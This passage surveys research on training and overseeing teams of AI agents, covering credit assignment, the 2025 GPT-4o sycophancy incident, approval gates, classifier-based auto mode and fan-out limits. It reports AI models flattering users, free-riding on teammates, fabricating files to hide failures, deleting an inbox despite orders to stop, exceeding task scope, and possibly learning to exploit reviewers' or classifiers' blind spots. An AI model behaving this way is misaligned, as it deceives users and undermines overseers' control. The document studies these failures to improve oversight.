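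Ben-Gal proves that rewarding only the agent whose output the system used is biased. If three buyers each propose an order and a router picks one, a buyer can raise its own reward under this rule by displacing another buyer's better proposal. In a preregistered trial with nine agents, a contribution-based signal led to faster learning than shared reward.

Agents that contribute little have appeared in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied ReMA, in which a planning agent works with a reasoning agent. They measured how much each agent's message affected the next one by blocking the model's attention to that message and recording how its predictions changed. Before training, both agents contributed. After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised what the planning agent had written, and the pair's score on MATH500 had fallen from 75.0 to 74.4.

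They trace much of this to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. Each turn counts for a half in a two-turn run but only a sixth in a six-turn run, so training favours short exchanges, and an agent that adds nothing keeps exchanges short. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With further changes, including credit for each message's influence, the score rose to 78.4. A developer who blames users' ratings for an idle checker may therefore be wrong about the cause.

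Developers can also have another model divide credit among the agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which a language model reads the full conversation and assesses each agent's contribution. This is easier than asking the user, but the survey of orchestration traces warns that a judge from the same model family as the agents can drift along with them, which makes its assessments uninformative.

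### Why examples of good behaviour are not enough

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by collecting plenty of runs in which the whole team behaved well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that such data can be insufficient. They consider learning from a fixed stock of recorded runs and preferences, with no chance to try anything new. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. They measure the distance from this goal by the Nash gap,

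$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \Big],$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the others. Each term is what one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else carries on.

The proof uses a pair of two-by-two games. In a purchasing example, the buyer bargains with a supplier's sales agent over a discount, and each prepares its case for either email or the phone. The buyer wants a large share of the discount, and the sales agent wants to keep that share small.

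| Buyer | Sales agent | Buyer's share in game 1 | Buyer's share in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Email | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phone | Phone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Email | Phone | 1 | 0 |
| Phone | Email | 0 | 1 |

In game 1, email beats the phone, so the equilibrium is for both sides to use email. In game 2, the equilibrium is for both to use the phone. Suppose the records contain only talks in which both sides used the same medium. These records include the equilibrium of whichever game is being played, but the buyer got half in every talk, and every comparison is equally likely to go either way in both games. The developer therefore can't work out which game it is, however much of this data there is. Whatever policies the developer chooses, their Nash gaps in the two games add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 in one of them.

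Records of mismatched talks, with the buyer on email and the sales agent on the phone, would make it possible to tell the two games apart. Under the logistic model, someone judging by the buyer's reward would prefer such a talk to a matched one 62% of the time in game 1 and 38% of the time in game 2, so a hundred of these comparisons would nearly always be enough.

For a single agent, data on the best policy are enough, because a cautious algorithm can stick to recorded behaviour. With several agents, one agent's caution doesn't stop another from profiting by a deviation that isn't in the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that it is enough for the data to cover the equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. If three agents each choose once among ten actions, only 28 of the 1,000 joint actions are the equilibrium or such a deviation.

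This guarantee makes the demanding assumptions that preferences follow the logistic model and that rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the situation. The algorithm in the proof is also too slow for practical use. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to data that include corrupted preferences, but its first case assumes even wider coverage. The guarantee is also modest, because a stable equilibrium may still be bad for the user. For example, the writer and checker may be in equilibrium when the checker skips its work because slow work scores badly.

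Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested a practical method with simulated preferences instead of human ones. In Overcooked, a video game in which two agents prepare and serve food together, the result depended heavily on the mix of recorded runs.

| Recorded runs | Average score |
|---|---|
| All by expert pairs | 3.36 |
| Three quarters expert, one quarter random | 35.26 |
| Half expert, one quarter with one expert and one less skilled agent, one quarter random | 221.80 |
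| Equal parts expert, one less skilled agent, two less skilled agents, random | 238.89 |

Runs with one weaker partner made the greatest difference, as the theory predicts. The evidence from the other games is less clear. In one, the mix hardly mattered, and in another, adding random runs was enough. In a chasing game that required precise moves, the share of expert runs mattered more than variety. Even in Overcooked, agents trained on the best mix scored zero without a strong enough penalty for straying from recorded behaviour.

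The records of a well-run purchasing team are likely to resemble the table's first row, because the agents work together as usual and their permissions rule out most experiments. To learn what happens when the checker stops reading, a developer would have to temporarily replace it with a worse one, preferably in a simulation where no real money is spent.

### Feedback in words, over several rounds

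A person watching the agents can also say in words which one went wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, built a training method around such comments. They used a version of Overcooked in which three agents had to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver a salad. Each agent saw only the part of the kitchen around it.

Training paused at most five times. At each pause, a person watched recordings of the agents and divided credit among them by writing a comment in plain language, such as that the red chef should be responsible for the onion. GPT-4o, a language model, identified the agent the comment was about and turned the comment into an additional reward by filling in a template. In this example, the new reward was the negative of the red chef's distance from the onion, so the chef earned more by moving closer.

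A weighting rule guarded against bad advice. The new reward was added to the earlier ones with a starting weight, and the weights of older rewards shrank. The new reward then gained weight if the agents did better on the game's original score, and otherwise lost weight, down to zero if necessary.

On a kitchen layout that forced the agents to cooperate across a partition, the full method reached an average return of 102.7. It reached 68.7 without the weighting rule, 45.3 when it turned comments into rewards without sorting them by agent, and 43.1 when it received feedback only once, at the start. Most of the benefit therefore depended on comments that responded to what the agents were doing at the time. These figures come from one game, and the main experiments used only three random starting points.

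Wang and colleagues also fed the system false praise, telling it that the agents had completed the task and had nothing to improve. The agents ended up slightly below the level they reached with no feedback. A theorem supports this result by showing that the final score exceeds the starting score by at least the total gain from helpful rounds, minus a bounded loss. The proof assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward and that the developer measures changes in the score accurately. The bound on the loss contains the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 at the discount factor used in the experiments, so the theorem still allows a bad round to do a lot of harm.

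More importantly, the protection depends on a score that everyone trusts. In the game, a delivered salad is worth 200 points whatever the human says about it. The purchasing firm has no such score for how well a week went. It could use spending or stock levels instead, but it asks the manager partly because those figures leave things out.

### How users made GPT-4o too agreeable

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and decided by 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

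According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

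A new signal can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours the honest answer. Once thumbs ratings make up more than 40% of the total weight, it favours the flattering one. Users rated single answers without asking for a flattering model, and OpenAI's choice of weight determined how their ratings changed the model for everyone.

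OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small share of users, and they liked it. This trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly relied on the same signal that had helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

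The episode is good evidence that user ratings can pull a deployed model in a direction that neither its users nor its developer intended. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the ratings removed. The case also involves a single chat model, so OpenAI did not have to work out which agent a rating applied to.

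### When careless approvals return as training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approvals of agents' actions could have a similar effect. Developers commonly train language models with human feedback and often judge deployed agents by signals such as completed tasks and user disapproval. An alert overseer may refuse a doubtful plan, while one tired by constant requests may accept it because the explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts tired approvals as successes along with careful ones, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers are then less likely to review plans carefully, which makes the next round of approvals worse. In the paper's words, "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". This can happen even if no one intends it and the agent does not aim to deceive its overseer.

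Carelessness alone would not produce the loop. Suppose an attentive manager approves 95% of good orders and 20% of bad ones, and a tired manager approves 98% and 90%. The tired manager's approvals still favour good orders, but by a much smaller margin, so the agents learn more slowly. Training on her approvals would reward bad orders if her carelessness depended on presentation, for example if she approved 99% of bad orders that came with a confident one-line summary but only 90% of good orders that came with an honest list of doubts. Showing that the loop occurs therefore requires evidence that style affects approval, as well as evidence that people get tired.

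Some of that evidence exists. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and preferred and trusted flattering models. The GPT-4o update shows that signals from users can affect a model's behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues also cite work in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but that work doesn't show that the agents learned to do so from careless approvals.

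The complete loop is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential one. They report no experiment in which training an agent on approvals from tired overseers made its plans easier to skim and overseers then reviewed those plans less well. It is also unclear how much approval data from deployed agents enters training. Developers increasingly use feedback from other models instead of people. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the agents, but it also reduces how much careless approvals could affect training.

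The loop could do more damage in a team than with one agent. Suppose the checker and then the manager approve a bad order without reading it. A shared reward then reinforces both the buyer's bad proposal and the checker's neglect, so the firm's automated check weakens along with its human one. This follows from the argument and the credit problem together, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows more signs of fatigue, which would test part of the conjecture. They also want developers to train on approvals only after auditing them against an independent measure of oversight quality. The developer of the purchasing system could plant a few bad orders each week and leave out of training the approvals from any week when the manager missed them.

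## Human approval before an action

The purchasing manager's decision immediately determines whether an order goes out, though it may also end up in training data months later. An approval gate is the part of the software that makes the order wait for her decision.

### How a gate works

The buyer agent can't place an order itself. It sends the order system a proposal with the supplier, the goods and the price, and the system holds it. Many gates then sort proposals in a fixed sequence, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes as a design pattern. Deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person. If the order goes to the manager, she reads a description of it and clicks "approve" or "refuse". The system then places the order or tells the buyer agent that she refused, in which case the agent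 can propose something else. Some gates also let the reviewer change a proposal. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a person can alter the details of an action or add context before it runs.

An approval gate guarantees that no action it covers runs without a human decision, provided nothing can bypass the gate. The gate has to be in the software that carries out actions, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

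The agent must also be unable to change the approval requirement. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents may freely edit files in the user's project folders. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires human approval, because it could alter the agent's permissions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar protection. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file selects the mode that skips permission checks, the session starts in manual mode instead.

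Finally, the action that runs must be the one the reviewer approved. If the buyer can change the quantity after the manager clicks, her approval covers an order she never saw, so the software should check the details again just before it acts.

Even a gate that meets these conditions guarantees only that the manager makes the decision. She may still decide badly, so the premise about her judgement needs evidence about how people actually review.

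### What the reviewer can see

Many approval prompts give the reviewer little information about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

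An action can also look harmless because the reason to refuse it lies several steps back. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the agent built the file from raw invoices.

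Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
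| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as they did with the short description, which matters to a manager with 200 orders a day.

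### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

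The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model) decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that only the classifier stopped 800 commands and only the tester stopped 6, which leaves 137 that both stopped and 110 that neither stopped.

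| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either a tester or the classifier could veto a command, the two together would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers therefore added 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. At their overall refusal rate they would have added about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

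If the classifier had only flagged commands and the testers had made the final decision, the same decisions by the testers would have stopped only 137 commands. The result therefore depends heavily on whether testers can overrule the classifier, although a visible warning would probably have made them more careful.

An 89% block rate, like any probabilistic guarantee, gives less protection over a long job. If an agent attempts five dangerous commands and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that the classifier stops all five is $0.89^5$, or about 56%. Real errors may not be independent, since a classifier may miss every instance of one kind of deletion and block every instance of another.

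Anthropic also reports that users of the product approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. Its safety system had already flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in their work as well as their reviewer. The grading model could also have made mistakes, and flagged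 sessions don't represent ordinary use.

The experiment is better evidence, but it also has limits. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, so the 89% figure is an incomplete measure of its performance. Still, the experiment shows convincingly that a person who is present, paid and able to block actions can stop very little.

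### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is when people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing too many. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and it can affect even the first prompt.

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers approved about 83% even early on. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. Most of the misses therefore need another explanation, such as automation bias, unclear commands or indifference to a test environment, and reducing the number of prompts would not fix those.

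Yan recruited people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of those 7, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. In Yan's study, the prompts were in plain language, the session lasted only minutes, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. The studies differ too much to isolate a cause, but they show that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have liked the idea.

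In another group, a model reviewed the actions first. It handled eight alone and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. There was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful, though the session was short.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said that they don't always read an agent's explanations closely because it takes too much time or attention. One said that following the agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. Attackers may exploit this inattention. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

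Many users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning some or all of them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. Frequent prompts can therefore reduce the number of actions a person reviews, even when the approval software works correctly.

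### Approving plans or irreversible steps

A person can also approve a plan once, before the work starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that works this way. A lead agent called the Orchestrator writes a plan in plain language and assigns each step to another agent, which might browse the web, write code or handle files. The user can edit the plan, request another or accept it, and the agents start work only after the user accepts. If the Orchestrator later judges that the plan no longer fits, it proposes a new one for the user to approve.

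In the purchasing firm, the manager might accept a plan to restock screws from the cheapest approved supplier for up to €3,000, and that one decision could cover 20 orders. Requiring approval guarantees that the agents don't start without an accepted plan, but not that each order follows it. In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator returns to the user with a new plan based on its own assessment of progress. A stricter system would have ordinary software check every order against the supplier and spending limit in the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, which is safe only if something ensures that the agent follows the plan.

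Magentic-UI adds a check on irreversible actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might do anything from opening a menu to making a payment, so a language model decides case by case whether to require approval. This directs the person's attention to the actions that are hardest to undo, but it depends on the labels and the model's judgement.

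| What the manager approves | What the gate guarantees | How a bad order can still go out |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | No order goes out before she decides on it | She approves it out of habit |
| The week's purchasing plan | Purchasing doesn't start before she accepts a plan | The order departs from the plan, or the plan was too vague to exclude it |
| Orders that the firm can't cancel | No order labelled as final goes out before she decides on it | The software labels it as cancellable |

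Twelve people tried Magentic-UI in an hour-long study. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and several found the plans easy to adjust. They wanted approval prompts for payments and emails, but half of them thought the agents didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Some also disliked having to approve a change they had just requested. Four asked for a third choice besides accepting and refusing, so they could tell the agents what to do instead.

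The system's strongest numerical result comes from a test of 162 questions that required web searches and work with files. The agents completed 30.3% of the questions alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each question. The simulated user could improve the agents' plan, answer their requests for help and give a final answer when they had none. It gave away the answer in up to 6% of cases. The test shows that help from a well-informed partner makes these agents more successful, but it doesn't show that a real person would notice a harmful step.

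In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This is a good reason to check work before errors spread through later steps. Neither this result nor the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code shows which arrangement stops more dangerous actions.

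Setting rules in advance can also reduce prompts, but people may put off the decisions. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. When asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions, less than the group that reviewed every action individually.

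### Finding errors in an agent's record

A manager who approves only the plan usually has to find mistakes in its execution by reading what the agents did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this with Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task, the agents had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agents couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agents had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

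The researchers then tried different ways of summarising the record. People caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agents' steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agents' assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants often explained their mistakes by saying that they trusted the result because the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still make an error in one of them, such as reading the wrong price.

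For the last study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes each and access to web search. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the old interface and 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers.

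People found errors faster with the new interface, but their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 3.64 to 4.82 on a scale from 1 to 7. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they give reason not to judge an oversight tool by its users' confidence or speed. If reviewers with several minutes and a search engine miss nearly half the errors, a manager approving an action from a one-line prompt is unlikely to do better on errors of the same kind.

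### What remains when a classifier reviews

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its Claude Code plans in August 2026. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who used to approve each command now see very few of them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. A classifier examines the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the contents of web pages and files, because attackers may have planted instructions there. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower check re-examines whatever the first one flags.

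In an earlier evaluation, this process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, which the company counts as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

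When a lead agent in a team gives a task to a helper agent, the instruction appears to the helper's classifier to come from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at handover and can block it. It also reviews the helper's actions when the results come back, but this review only adds a warning. In the purchasing firm, a gate on the buyer alone could likewise treat the planner's request for 9,000 boxes of screws as the manager's.

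When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The software involves a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If an agent kept attempting something dangerous and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of the first three would get through about 30% of the time. Agents don't usually behave like this, and repeated attempts at the same action may all fail for the same reason. Still, allowing retries gives the agent extra chances that the refusal rate for a single attempt doesn't account for.

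Under this arrangement, the person still sets the task, writes the rules about what the agent may touch, answers occasional questions and inspects the finished work. She has moved from "in the loop" to mostly "over the loop". If she does nothing, any action the classifier allows goes ahead. The gate now guarantees that the classifier decides on every covered action before it runs, which is a weaker guarantee for anyone who needs a person's consent.

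The case for replacing human approval with the classifier is that it protects people better than the approvals they actually give. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, and it didn't get worse over time. It also gives some protection to the many users who would otherwise turn the prompts off. Keeping a human approval step that stops 14% of dangerous commands mainly preserves the appearance of control, and it makes the person look responsible for commands she barely read.

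One objection to replacing human approval with a classifier is that a user who approves actions out of habit is a low standard for comparison. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Some decisions also depend on facts only the user knows, such as whether she still needs an old timesheet. A classifier can estimate her wishes from her messages, but it can't consent for her.

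Independent evidence is limited too. Yan cites a stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority after deliberately ambiguous requests. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's agents through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without permission checks, so this result is stronger evidence about the underlying models than about the classifier.

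Agents in an adaptive team that are trained on the classifier's decisions could learn to exploit its blind spots, and none of these tests measures that risk. They could also learn to exploit a careless manager's blind spots, but those differ from manager to manager. Every customer who uses the same classifier is exposed to the same blind spots, so a successful trick could spread much further.

On present evidence, it is reasonable to let a tested classifier replace people in routine approvals. That evidence does not justify removing people from rare, irreversible decisions, because Anthropic's experiment tested people who were clicking through a stream of ordinary prompts. The purchasing firm could let software enforce the budget and a classifier screen daily orders, while the manager approves the plan and any large, irreversible payment. Either the manager or the classifier should be able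 to block such a payment. If the manager could overrule the classifier with the same quick click as before, the firm would lose much of the protection the classifier adds.

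## One person supervising many agents

Once a classifier screens the daily orders, the purchasing manager is on the loop and has time to spare, so her employer may well ask her to watch more agents. For more than twenty years, robotics researchers have studied how many agents one person can handle.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the idea that a robot's performance declines after its operator turns to something else. Neglect time is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions. The number of robots one person can run at once, called fan-out, follows from these two:

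$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

Suppose an agent works well alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the manager's attention. It takes up 4 minutes in every 24, a sixth of her time, so she can manage six such agents. While she deals with one, the other five work unattended.

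She can supervise six agents only if they need her one at a time. If 20 and 4 minutes are averages and the actual times vary at random, two agents will often need her at once. With exponentially distributed times, a standard queueing calculation puts only about four of the six on course at any moment. People also misjudge how long a robot can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can work alone from the time its supervisor thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots one person could supervise. The further the supervisor's estimate is from the robot's real ability, the further the number actually supervised falls below the limit.

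A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can go longer without attention because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

The estimate fails for agents that depend on one another, because it assumes that neglecting one agent does no harm to the others. If the planner misreads the stock levels, the buyer orders the wrong goods, and the checker approves them because they are within budget. Suppose each of six agents goes off course at random, after 20 minutes on average, and any agent that does so spoils the work of the rest. The first will then go off course after an average of 20/6 minutes, or 3 minutes 20 seconds. If the whole team stops while the manager spends 4 minutes fixing the problem, it does useful work less than half the time. Her interaction time would probably grow as well, since she can't correct the buyer without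 reading what the planner told it.

The number of agents can also change during the day, for example when a lead agent starts several helpers. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them to name the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. Small changes in the number of drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. After an increase of eight, people did worse than when the number had stayed the same, and after a decrease of eight they did better. Small decreases brought less relief than expected. People reported as much work as before, or more than when the number had been low all along. The experiment tested perception more than supervision, and as Hunt and colleagues say, software could do most of this monitoring. Still, a manager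 who can handle a steady twelve agents may struggle if the number suddenly rises from four to twelve.

### Commands that come too early

The fan-out estimate assumes that performance declines with neglect. But research on robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours, has found that performance sometimes improves with neglect. In these cases, called "neglect benevolence", an operator gets a better result by leaving the swarm alone for a while before giving a command.

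In an invented example, a group of robots is heading for a mark 100 metres away and covers half the remaining distance every minute. As it sets off, the operator decides she wants it to stop at 50 metres instead. If she sends the new command immediately, the group reaches 25 metres after one minute and 37.5 after two, and it takes six minutes to come within a metre of the new goal. If she waits one minute, the group is already at 50 metres when her command arrives and stays there, so it is in place five minutes sooner.

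Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, prove that for a class of linear systems, waiting before giving a swarm a new command can improve its performance, and they give an algorithm for finding the best moment. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that operators can learn to approximate that moment, and that a display of how closely the robots agree can help.

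In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around a field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together, so it helped to keep the group close. Each command to change direction introduced new, small errors in every robot's heading, which the robots then corrected by averaging with their neighbours.

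| Condition | Average commands | How well connected the swarm was | Average targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.81 | 0.084 | 19.86 |
| 10-second delay in each direction | 17.76 | 0.111 | 16.71 |
| The same delay, with a display predicting the robots' positions | 18.86 | 0.116 | 18.86 |

People gave fewer commands when there was a delay, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues count this as support for neglect benevolence, the idea that a command can work better if the operator waits before giving it. But the delay also made people find fewer targets, and a predictive display recovered most of that loss. The experiment is good evidence that frequent commands can break up a group, but only indirect evidence that a given command would have worked better later, because nobody varied the timing of individual commands.

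Intervening at once is therefore good advice when a payment is about to leave the account, but it can be bad advice when the supervisor wants to redirect the agents. Suppose the purchasing manager sees at ten o'clock that screws are running low and finds no order on her live list. She tells the buyer to order 1,000 boxes. The planner had already asked for 1,000 at half past nine, and the buyer was still collecting quotes, so by noon the firm has bought 2,000. A better instruction would be to hold a dangerous action immediately, but to find out what the agents are already doing before redirecting them.

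Waiting is also risky with adaptive agents. The simulated robots follow fixed rules that bring them into agreement, but a buying agent that has started to split orders may keep doing so if the manager leaves it alone. She has to know whether the team is settling or drifting, and the swarm experiments don't show that people can tell the difference in a team of language-model agents.

### More states than a person can tell apart

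The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described a general limit on control, the law of requisite variety, in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Suppose a system can get into $D$ different situations, its controller has $R$ different responses, and no response produces the same outcome in two different situations. The controller must then use at least one response in $D/R$ or more situations, and each of these ends differently, so there are at least $D/R$ possible outcomes. To bring about the same outcome every time, the controller needs at least as many responses as situations.

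If each of ten agents can be working normally, waiting or off course, the team has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, joint states. At one state a second, the manager would need more than 16 hours to see them all once. If she can only let the team continue, pause it or restart it, the law implies that at least 19,683 different outcomes remain.

The law does not by itself prevent one person from supervising ten agents, because she need only distinguish states that call for different responses. Pausing the team may be the right response to thousands of states, and she doesn't care how the resulting pauses differ. If she has three possible responses, she has to recognise only three classes of state.

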